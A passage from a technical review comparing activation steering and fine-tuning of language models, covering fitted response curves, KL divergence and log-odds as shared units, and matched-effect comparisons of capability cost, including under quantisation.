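The constant m₀ marks where the line meets the region, L sets how quickly the decay begins, and k sets how steep it becomes. Each has one value for positive m and another for negative m, because models often respond differently in the two directions. The predicted scores are

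preference = (am + β) D(m) + c

utility = β′ D′(m) + c′

The coefficient a measures how well the intervention lines up with the target concept, and D′ has the same form as D with its own constants. Near m = 0 the decay is slight, so preference changes almost linearly with m, but farther from 0 the decay dominates. Utility has no term in m alone because the theory assumes that the intervention does not push directly towards or away from valid answers.

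### How well the curves fit

Xu and colleagues tested seven interventions on both Gemma and Qwen: two weight updates, two LoRAs, two trained steering vectors and one difference-of-means vector. The data covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The researchers varied m and fitted the curves to the measured scores.

The reported R² of each fit is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. For every intervention, R² averaged over the three datasets was between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and at least 0.98 for utility. This suggests that the methods' curves have a similar shape.

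However, the formula is flexible enough to fit many different curves. The preference curve has nine constants, and for large m its main term is proportional to m^(1 − 2k). Preference therefore levels off if k is exactly one half, returns towards a baseline if k is larger, and keeps growing if k is smaller.

The researchers also fitted the constants on training questions and used them unchanged to predict results on test questions, which is harder. The table shows R² for preference on AxBench. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and RePS is an objective that learns from preferences between answers.

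| Intervention | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update, SFT | −4.25 | −12.03 |
| Weight update, RePS | −1.16 | −3.82 |
| LoRA, SFT | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Steering vector, difference of means | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Steering vector, SFT | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Curves fitted directly to the test questions again had R² values of at least 0.93, so the shape carried over to new questions. For weight updates and most of the LoRAs, the fitted constants did not carry over, so the same multiplier could have quite different effects on the two sets of questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that interventions whose shift depends on the input are more sensitive to the choice of data. The AxBench test set had only eight questions per concept, and weight updates and LoRAs did better on the other two datasets, with some exceptions.

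### Why a shared curve does not give a shared unit

Even a perfect fit would not make m = 1 equally strong for steering and LoRA. Suppose a developer makes an intervention's shift c times larger and divides its multiplier by c. The new multiplier is m′ = m/c, and the model is exactly the same as before. Substituting m = cm′ into the decay function gives

D = (1 + (m′ − m₀/c)²/(L/c²))^(−k)

and the term am becomes (ca)m′. The formula keeps its form, with m₀/c in place of m₀, L/c² in place of L and ca in place of a. The curve fits exactly as well as before.

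With c = 2, for example, constants of m₀ = 2, L = 16 and a = 0.5 become 1, 4 and 1. The model at m = 4 is now labeled m′ = 2, and both versions of the formula predict the same scores for it. Because the fitted constants adjust to any choice of unit, a high R² cannot show which multiplier of one method is equivalent to a given multiplier of another.

The ratio m/√L stays the same under this change, since m and √L shrink by the same factor. It could measure dose, meaning how far an intervention has moved along its own decay curve. But L comes from fitting the model's answers, so the ratio no longer measures the size of the internal change. Two methods with the same ratio can also have different effects, because their values of a, m₀ and k may differ.

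The framework can still be useful without a common unit. Xu and colleagues used it to design SPLIT, a training objective that rewards a larger gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. SPLIT matched or beat the other objectives on most of the tests, for all three kinds of intervention.

### Functions that only one method can produce

A common formula might suggest that any fine-tuned model has an equivalent steered model. Adila and colleagues show that this holds only approximately and under certain conditions. They start with the type of MLP layer found in most current models:

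MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

The matrices W_g and W_u each transform the input h, φ is a non-linear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d turns the product into the layer's output. Adding a small vector Δh to the input changes the intermediate results W_g h and W_u h by W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Adding small changes ΔW_g and ΔW_u to the matrices instead changes those results by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. If these changes agree, the two interventions have nearly the same effect on the output.

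The agreement holds only for small interventions, because the calculation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change. The Δh that matches the effect of a weight change generally depends on h, so a fixed steering vector can match it on one input but not on another. Changing W_d also adds a term that steering can reproduce after the MLP but not before it.

Adila and colleagues also give an example in which neither fine-tuning nor steering can reproduce the other's effect. A layer receives a number x and produces two numbers, x + F(x) and 0, where F(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning can change how the layer uses F(x) but not x itself, which passes through unchanged. Their version of steering multiplies the whole output by a learned matrix, so it can only act on the sum of x and F(x). The table shows what each method can do to the second number, with an added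 column for an ordinary steering vector.

| Input x | Fine-tuning | Learned matrix | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −q | t |
| 1 | p | 2q | t |

No values of p, q and t make any two columns equal unless all the changes are zero, but the changes can have the same average size. With p = 2 and t = 1, fine-tuning and the steering vector both move the second number by 1 on average, but fine-tuning moves it only for the positive input, while steering moves it for both inputs.

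The example holds F fixed, but training F as well could allow more. The difference may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Adila and colleagues report that learned steering used 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of its accuracy, on average across tasks and models. Training both together raised performance by up to 3.8 per cent over either alone.

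### When an exact conversion exists

In a few cases, a developer can convert fine-tuning into a steering coefficient exactly. The simplest case is training only a layer's bias. The change in the bias, Δb, is a steering vector, because the layer adds it to its output for every input. If Δb has length 10 after 200 steps and points the same way as a steering vector of length 5 applied at the same place, those 200 steps are equivalent to α = 2. The developer can convert any number of steps this way only if Δb keeps the same direction throughout training. If the direction changes, no coefficient on the original vector reproduces the later models.

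A rank-1 LoRA comes close to this case, because it is a steering vector weighted by the input. Its shift is

s(A·h)B

where s(A·h) acts as the steering coefficient of the vector B. If this coefficient is between 3.9 and 4.1 on every input, the LoRA is almost the same as steering with α = 4. If it is 8 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, the average is still 4, but the LoRA steers half the inputs twice as hard and leaves the rest alone.

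At higher ranks, the shift can vary in direction as well as size. An exact conversion then requires the LoRA to add the same vector on every input, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this.

### Distance in weight space

One could instead measure how far an intervention moves the weights, for example as the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. Steering does not change the weights, so this distance is zero at every coefficient. Xu and colleagues count the steering vector as a change to the bias, which gives it a non-zero distance but does not make it comparable with a change to a matrix. A bias change of length 1 shifts the layer's output by 1 on every input, while a matrix change of size 1 can shift it by up to 100 on an input of length 100, or not at all if the input has no component in the directions the change affects.

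Weight distance is also unreliable for comparing fine-tuned models with one another. In the MLP formula above, a developer can double every entry of W_u and halve every entry of W_d. The two changes cancel on every input, so the model behaves as before even though its old and new weights are far apart. A later change to W_d would then have the same effect as in the original model at only half the size. Weight distance is more informative within a single training run, where it can show how far successive versions of a model have moved from the same starting point.

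## The change in the output distribution as a shared unit

Steering and fine-tuning can affect a model's text only by changing the probabilities of its next tokens. A team could therefore run the original and modified models on the same text and measure the difference between their probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This requires only the two models' outputs, so it works for any method, and its unit, the nat, does not depend on how a steering vector was scaled.

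### KL divergence

Suppose the original model gives token y the probability p(y) and the modified model gives it q(y). The KL divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If an intervention changes this to 80 per cent "yes" and 20 per cent "no", the divergence is

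0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats

If the original model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, a steered model and a fine-tuned model that both answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time have the same KL divergence from it, 0.22 nats, even if one took a steering coefficient of 4 and the other took 500 training steps. A model that answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time also has a divergence of 0.22 nats, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed but not in which direction.

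### Why it grows as α²

The two-token model also shows how KL divergence grows as steering gets stronger. Steering changes the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is the log-odds of "yes", log(p/(1 − p)). The table starts from a 50 per cent probability of "yes" and compares the exact divergence with a quadratic approximation, one eighth of the squared change in log-odds.

| Change in log-odds | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence (nats) | Quadratic approximation |
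|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.3 | 8.0 |

Doubling a small change quadruples the divergence, while doubling a large one multiplies it by only about 2.5.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the quadratic rule for a real transformer. Let z be the vector that the final matrix turns into scores, and w_y the row of that matrix for token y. Softmax then gives

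log p(y) = w_y·z − A(z), with A(z) = log Σ exp(w_y·z)

If an intervention changes z by Δz, putting this expression into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − ∇A(z)·Δz

This is the gap between the function A and its tangent at z. The tangent has the same value and slope as A, so the constant and linear terms cancel, and for a small Δz the gap is approximately quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ H Δz

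The matrix H, the second derivative of A, is the Fisher information of the output. It equals the covariance of the rows w_y under the model's token probabilities. For two tokens and a change in log-odds, H reduces to p(1 − p). This is 1/4 at p = 0.5, which gives the factor of 1/8 in the table.

Steering usually acts on an earlier layer. If it shifts the stream there by δh, the remaining layers turn the shift into Δz ≈ Jδh, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of z with respect to the steered stream. Substituting this gives

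KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, with G = JᵀHJ

Wang and colleagues describe G as the Fisher information pulled back to the steered layer. For a steering vector, δh = αv, so

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv

For a given prompt and vector, only α² varies. The same reasoning applies when a developer scales a finished LoRA's update by a small multiplier.

The matrix G also helps explain why relative norm failed as a common unit. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly a push along each of its main directions disturbs the output. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that these eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Two vectors of the same length can therefore produce KL divergences that differ by a factor of more than a million.

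### Choices that change the number

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats means little unless we know what text it was measured on. An adapter trained on insecure code might change answers about programming a great deal but barely change answers about cooking. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour to measure the disturbance to everything else. On prompts that elicit the behaviour, KL divergence also includes the intended change. Wang and colleagues deal with this by leaving out the tokens that express the target concept, such as "run" and "runs", and comparing only the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens.

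The divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 99.9 per cent. KL(p‖q), which averages over the original model's outputs, is 2.76 nats, because "no" was a common answer and has almost disappeared. KL(q‖p), which averages over the changed model's outputs, is 0.69 nats and could never exceed log 2, however close "yes" came to certainty. For small changes, the two directions give nearly the same figure.

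A team must also decide whether to report the divergence per token or per response. By the chain rule for KL divergence, a response's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000, so longer responses look more strongly modified.

The same total divergence can have different effects depending on when the intervention acts. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, apply the chain rule to diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text over many steps. In their analysis, each step adds a divergence of about ½cα² and an effect of sα, where c and s vary from step to step. For a given total divergence, the effect is largest when α is proportional to s/c at each step, so a constant α has a smaller effect unless s/c is the same throughout.

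### Equal KL divergence with unequal effects

If researchers agreed on the prompts, the direction and the length, KL divergence would be a consistent measure of disturbance. Raj's control experiments show that it would still not measure how strongly an intervention affects behaviour. He took 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient that he had selected for their effect within a capability budget, and replaced the learned vector in each with two sets of 20 random vectors. Vectors in the first set had the same length as the learned vector. For the second set, he adjusted the coefficient until the KL divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours was within 10 per cent of the learned vector's, which succeeded in 94.7 per cent of attempts.

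The learned vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.001. The table gives the averages for each model.

| Model | Learned vectors | Random, same length | Random, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
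| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

At 92 of the 109 points, the learned vector's gain also exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the gains from random vectors with matched KL divergence. This check is needed because large effects in opposite directions could average out to near zero. Raj acknowledges that the percentile is imprecise, with only 20 random vectors per point.

The quadratic formula shows why equal disturbance does not give equal effect. If s is a score for the behaviour and ∇s is its gradient at the steered layer, a small push changes the score by about αv·∇s. Fixing the KL divergence at κ nats fixes α at √(2κ/vᵀGv), so

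Δs ≈ √(2κ) × v·∇s / √(vᵀGv)

The effect still depends on how closely the vector aligns with the gradient of the behaviour. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so most of the disturbance it causes is unrelated to the behaviour.

Random vectors are an extreme case, since a team would normally compare two methods that both aim at the behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested intermediate cases. They steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy with 960 other vectors, all at a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, and measured how much the gap between the scores of two answers changed. The cosine in the table is 1 for a vector that points the same way as the learned one, 0 for one perpendicular to it and −1 for one that points the opposite way.

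| Average cosine with the learned vector | Average effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 |
| 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.07 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.13 |
| 1.00 (the learned vector) | 4.23 |

At nearly the same KL divergence, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vectors only loosely aligned with the learned one had most of its effect, so two reasonable steering methods might differ much less than a learned vector and a random one. The results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

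Completely random vectors had 26.5 per cent of the learned vector's effect in this experiment, far more than in Raj's. This may be because Raj averaged over pushes towards and away from each behaviour. If any disturbance tends to make a model less sycophantic, for example, that change would count as a gain when steering away from sycophancy and a loss when steering towards it, and the two would largely cancel out.

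### What matched controls can show

Matching KL divergence helps test whether an effect is specific to a direction. A steering vector that reduces sycophancy might work because it represents sycophancy, or because any sufficiently large disturbance would do the same. Random vectors of the same length are a weak control, since they may disturb the output much less. Scaling them to produce the same KL divergence as the steering vector removes that difference.

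Luo and colleagues set each coefficient using only neutral prompts, so that nobody could tune it for the behaviour score. The learned vector outperformed all 320 random vectors, as well as 320 vectors drawn from the eight directions in which activations varied most. A third control randomly swapped the positive and negative examples in about half of the original pairs before averaging. Four of the 320 vectors produced this way had a larger effect than the learned vector, which therefore failed the study's strict threshold. All four had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the learned vector, so this control partly compared the vector with near copies of itself.

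Luo and colleagues conclude that matching fixes "an operating point rather than a dose". A comparison at 0.1 nats doesn't show what would happen at 0.4 nats, even though the quadratic rule suggests that doubling the coefficient would produce a change of that size.

Researchers can also use KL divergence to compare the side effects of interventions that have the same intended effect. Wang and colleagues adjusted several steering methods until each gave the target verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", the same total probability relative to the alternatives. Their own method disturbed the other tokens least. In GPT-2 Small, the median ratio of another method's divergence to theirs ranged from 1.4 to 6.5.

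### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling

Researchers who train models with reinforcement learning had faced this problem earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest reward. The rewards came from a proxy, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for the people, so the researchers could track the gold score, the one that mattered, as well as the proxy score that the methods optimised.

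The gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but along different curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the best fits were

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants with different values for each method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the gold reward and to make it decline again. Without a penalty on divergence, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grew only with about the logarithm of n.

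Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. They point out that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, which both methods directly optimise.

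They calculated the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

Later work extended the curves to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the square root with a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a divergence of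 K nats can raise the average reward by at most

σ√(2K)

With a KL divergence of 2 nats, the gain can be at most 2σ, and with 8 nats at most 4σ. A second limit depends on how much preference data the developer has. KL divergence therefore sets only an upper limit on the effect in this model, and a poorly chosen intervention can produce a divergence of 8 nats with no gain.

### KL divergence and forgetting

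KL divergence may be a better guide to capability loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and measured how much of their earlier capability the models lost. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on the new task with less capability loss and a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

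They studied the relation more closely in a small network that was first trained on data including pictures of clothing, then trained to tell even digits from odd ones. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the new task, both training methods followed the same curve. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
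| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In this network, the change in the output predicted forgetting much better than the size of the internal change did. In language models, KL divergence still explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

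Other studies found a weaker relation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 (R² = 0.27) between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on academic questions, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers produced a smaller divergence than ordinary supervised fine-tuning (39 against 48) but a larger loss on other tasks (35 points against 29). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models.

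The choice of text used to measure divergence may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL divergence measured on the old task. A small divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. Developers often can't measure divergence on everything a model could do before, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor that needs only the new task.

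All these studies compared training methods. Steering might cause more or less forgetting than fine-tuning at the same KL divergence, so researchers would need to test both methods before using the nat even as a measure of forgetting.

### Log-odds as a common scale

Log-odds are the most promising output unit, because one study has used them to put two different controls on a single scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues combined steering with in-context examples (sample questions and answers placed in the prompt) in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They gave it up to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona while steering it towards or away from that persona.

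Their model comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. They treat steering as a change to the starting log-odds and examples as evidence. In the notation used here, the log-odds of the answer that matches the persona are

b + aα + γNᶜ

where α is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and c are constants fitted to the data. The exponent c is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. On settings left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

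The formula converts steering into an equivalent number of examples. Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, since √16 = 4. With α = 1 it needs 9, and with α = 2 it needs 4. The first unit of steering replaces seven examples and the second replaces five, although each adds 1 to the log-odds.

Log-odds also make effects on different questions easier to compare. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but raises a probability of 1 per cent to only 7 per cent. In percentage points, the first effect looks six times as large, although the same intervention could have produced both.

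The formula worked for coefficients between about −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but it did not fit the results of stronger steering. It describes averages over many prompts, and it covers only concepts with two alternatives. In some models, including Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show whether a LoRA would simply add another term to the formula.

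A team could still compare the log-odds of a fine-tuned model's answers with those of a steered model's. But the log-odds in this study are for the answer that matches the persona, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted to change. The preference score that Xu and colleagues use is likewise the log-odds of one answer against its opposite. Saying that steering and fine-tuning both add 2 to these log-odds means they have the same effect, measured in log-odds instead of percentage points.

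The log-odds between two answers do not capture changes in the rest of the output distribution, whereas KL divergence does. Suppose a model gives a favourable answer a probability of 40 per cent, an unfavourable one 10 per cent and everything else 50 per cent. An intervention changes these figures to 4, 1 and 95 per cent. The log-odds are unchanged because the favourable answer is still four times as likely as the unfavourable one, but the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is 0.83 nats. A team that matches two interventions on log-odds has matched their effects on the relative preference between the two answers, but still needs to measure separately how each changed the rest of the model's output.

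## Matching interventions on the behaviour they produce

Two interventions can have the same relative norm or KL divergence and still change a model's behaviour by different amounts. A team can avoid this problem by choosing each method's setting so that all the methods produce the same effect, instead of using a common unit. In such a matched-effect comparison, the method that reduces capability less is more efficient.

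### The procedure

A team comparing steering with fine-tuning would take these steps:

1. Fix a measure of effect and one or more measures of capability cost before running any experiment.
2. Sweep each method's control upwards from zero and measure the effect at every setting.
3. Exclude settings where the output collapses, using one definition of collapse for all methods.
4. Choose an effect level that every method reaches within its remaining settings. The level should be an absolute amount, since half of each method's own maximum can mean different effects.
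5. Interpolate to find the setting at which each method reaches that level.
6. Run the methods at those settings on fresh data, check that their effects agree, and measure the capability cost with a confidence interval.
7. Repeat at other effect levels, because cost-effect curves can cross.

Take the team that wants a chat model to admit more often that it doesn't know an answer. It could measure the effect as the rise, in percentage points, in the share of unanswerable questions that the model admits it can't answer. Suppose the sweeps give these results:

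| Method | Setting | Effect | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | α = 1 | 6 | 0% |
| Steering | α = 2 | 14 | 1% |
| Steering | α = 3 | 26 | 2% |
| Steering | α = 4 | 34 | 6% |
| Steering | α = 5 | 9 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning | 100 steps | 4 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 200 steps | 12 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 300 steps | 24 | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 400 steps | 38 | 1% |

At α = 5 almost half the replies are repetitive or never end, so the team excludes that setting. Steering then reaches an effect of at most 34 and fine-tuning at most 38, and the team decides to match them at 20. Steering passes 20 between α = 2 and α = 3, and fine-tuning passes it between 200 and 300 steps. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring points gives

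α = 2 + (20 − 14)/(26 − 14) = 2.5

steps = 200 + 100 × (20 − 12)/(24 − 12) ≈ 267

The true curves may bend between the tested settings, so the team has to run both models and measure the effect again. Suppose the steered model has an effect of 17 instead of 20. If steering loses E²/200 points at an effect of E, as in the earlier numerical example, it loses 1.4 points at 17 and 2.0 at 20. The mismatch alone would make the loss from steering look 0.6 points smaller than it would be at 20. The team should raise α slightly and repeat the measurement.

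Once the effects match, both models answer the same 1,000 new general knowledge questions. Only the fine-tuned model is right on 49 of them, and only the steered model is right on 36, so the fine-tuned model is 1.3 percentage points more accurate. Because both methods started from the same model, this is also the difference in how much they reduced accuracy. Its standard error is about √(49 + 36)/1,000, or 0.9 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The interval includes zero, so the team can't yet tell which method reduces accuracy less for the same effect. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.4 to 2.2, which would be evidence that fine-tuning does.

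This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Another training run or another set of examples for the steering vector would give slightly different models, so the team should also repeat the whole procedure several times.

Researchers need to check for collapse before the sweep as well as after it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes 66 others. For each steering vector, they looked for the widest range of coefficients that produced no degenerate text, then tested five evenly spaced values within it. Because the width of this range varied between vectors, they compared the total change over each vector's range rather than the change per unit of the coefficient.

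### Why the score does not need a natural unit

A model's score for admitting ignorance depends on the questions and on how strict the judge is, so a change of 20 points has no meaning outside the test. The score may therefore seem as arbitrary as a steering coefficient.

A behavioural score can be used to match two interventions even if it would not work as a unit of strength. The team only has to give both models the same questions, score the answers by the same rule and find equal results.

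The test must not favour one method. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from activations at the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. If a team also measures the effect with multiple-choice questions, the test closely resembles the data used to build the vector, which gives the vector an advantage over a LoRA trained on written answers. The two models could then score the same on the test and still behave differently in conversation.

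### Ways to sweep fine-tuning

A team can sweep fine-tuning in several ways, which can lead to different capability costs at the same effect.

The option that takes the least compute is to save checkpoints during one training run and treat each as a setting. The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect side effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment typically appeared only after the model had completed 75 to 100 per cent of its learning on the task. Two late checkpoints may therefore be almost equally good at the task while only one misbehaves outside it. Stopping early avoided the misalignment completely in five of seven cases with two large open models.

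A team can also train separate models at different learning rates. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools and tested it on a broad set of earlier capabilities. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use than a run with a higher rate and larger batches, but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier capabilities. Someone who tested only the second run would have attributed its larger loss to fine-tuning itself.

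In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, longer training did not fully substitute for a higher learning rate. A third pass over the data at a low rate added a little to the gain from two passes, but did not match two passes at higher rates. A run at a low rate may therefore have no checkpoint that matches the effect of a run at a higher rate.

The remaining option is to train one model and multiply its weight change by a number m between 0 and 1. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) used this to check whether fine-tuned models had moved further from the original than their gain on the task required. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) recommend this scaling over retuning hyperparameters. In their experiments the scores changed smoothly with m, whereas small changes to the training settings could alter the model a lot. Changing m also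 requires no further training.

However, scaling down an update does not always give a milder version of the same result. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fine-tuned reward models, which score how good an answer is, and tried to limit the change with a multiplier on the update, early stopping and a lower LoRA rank. With a Llama model, a multiplier of 0.75 helped somewhat, but smaller multipliers substantially reduced performance on both the training domain and a new one.

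Sweeping only one control can reverse a conclusion. Earlier work had found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found the same when they used only the learning rate that was best for the new task. But when they tested many learning rates on GPT-2 and saved checkpoints from each run, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage when they trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics.

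When several fine-tuned models reach the chosen effect, the team should use the one that loses the least capability, and it should search just as widely over steering layers and vectors.

### Choosing the capability tests

The result also depends on which capabilities the team measures. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss from fine-tuning appeared on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a reply that follows instructions. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and other multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable, so a team that used only those tests would have missed most of the loss.

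Running every test at every setting takes a lot of compute, but a few well-chosen tests may be enough to choose a setting. Joshi and colleagues looked for sets of three tests that led to the same choice of hyperparameters as their full suite of nine. Based on one new task, they selected a mathematics test, a test of refusing harmful requests, and MMLU. These three tests also led to the same choices as the full suite on the other two new tasks.

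Some side effects don't show up in tests of general capability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that adds a steering vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies an unwanted trait, such as hallucination, so that training does less to build the trait into the weights. For Qwen2.5 7B trained on hallucination data, raising the coefficient from 0 to 3 reduced the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while MMLU accuracy changed by less than a point. With Llama 3.1 8B and a sycophancy vector, the success rate instead rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent.

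The best method can also depend on which side effect is measured. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven side effects into one score and found that the ranking of steering methods changed from one measure to another. A single average can hide these differences, so a team should also report the separate results.

### Capability cost at equal effect in quantised models

*Steering Under Compression* used matching to test whether steering damages a quantised model more than the original. Developers often quantise a model to save memory, storing its weights with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. The study compared 16-bit weights (FP16) with an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4). It included no fine-tuning, so its results cannot show whether steering is more efficient than fine-tuning.

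The main experiment steered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 towards more positive or negative sentiment, which a separate classifier scored. A second experiment steered the length of the models' reasoning and added Gemma 2 9B. The study left Gemma out of the sentiment experiment because that model needed a coefficient range about ten times as wide.

For each run, the study started with the FP16 model and set the target effect level at

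E* = baseline + f × (extreme − baseline)

where the baseline is the unsteered score, the extreme is the score farthest from it in the sweep, and f is a fraction. It then found the coefficient α* at which each precision reached that level on its own curve. The drop in accuracy at that coefficient, cap(0) − cap(α*), is the iso-effect capability cost, where iso-effect means "at equal effect". Because MMLU barely registers steering at the last token position, the study measured accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems.

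The fraction f started at one half. If steering the FP16 model at that level reduced accuracy by 10 points or more, f was lowered to 0.4 and then, if necessary, to 0.3. All 15 FP16 sentiment runs stayed under the 10-point limit at one of these levels, and the average loss was between 2 and 5 points per model. The results cover only moderate steering, because the rule rejects any level that greatly reduces FP16 accuracy.

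A quantised model needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the FP16 model's coefficient to produce the same sentiment. Steering the models with equal coefficients would therefore often have produced unequal effects.

The table shows the drop in accuracy from steering in each quantised format minus the drop in FP16, with 90 per cent intervals. A value of 0.010 is one percentage point, and negative values mean that steering reduced accuracy less in the quantised model.

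| Model | INT8 minus FP16 | NF4 minus FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

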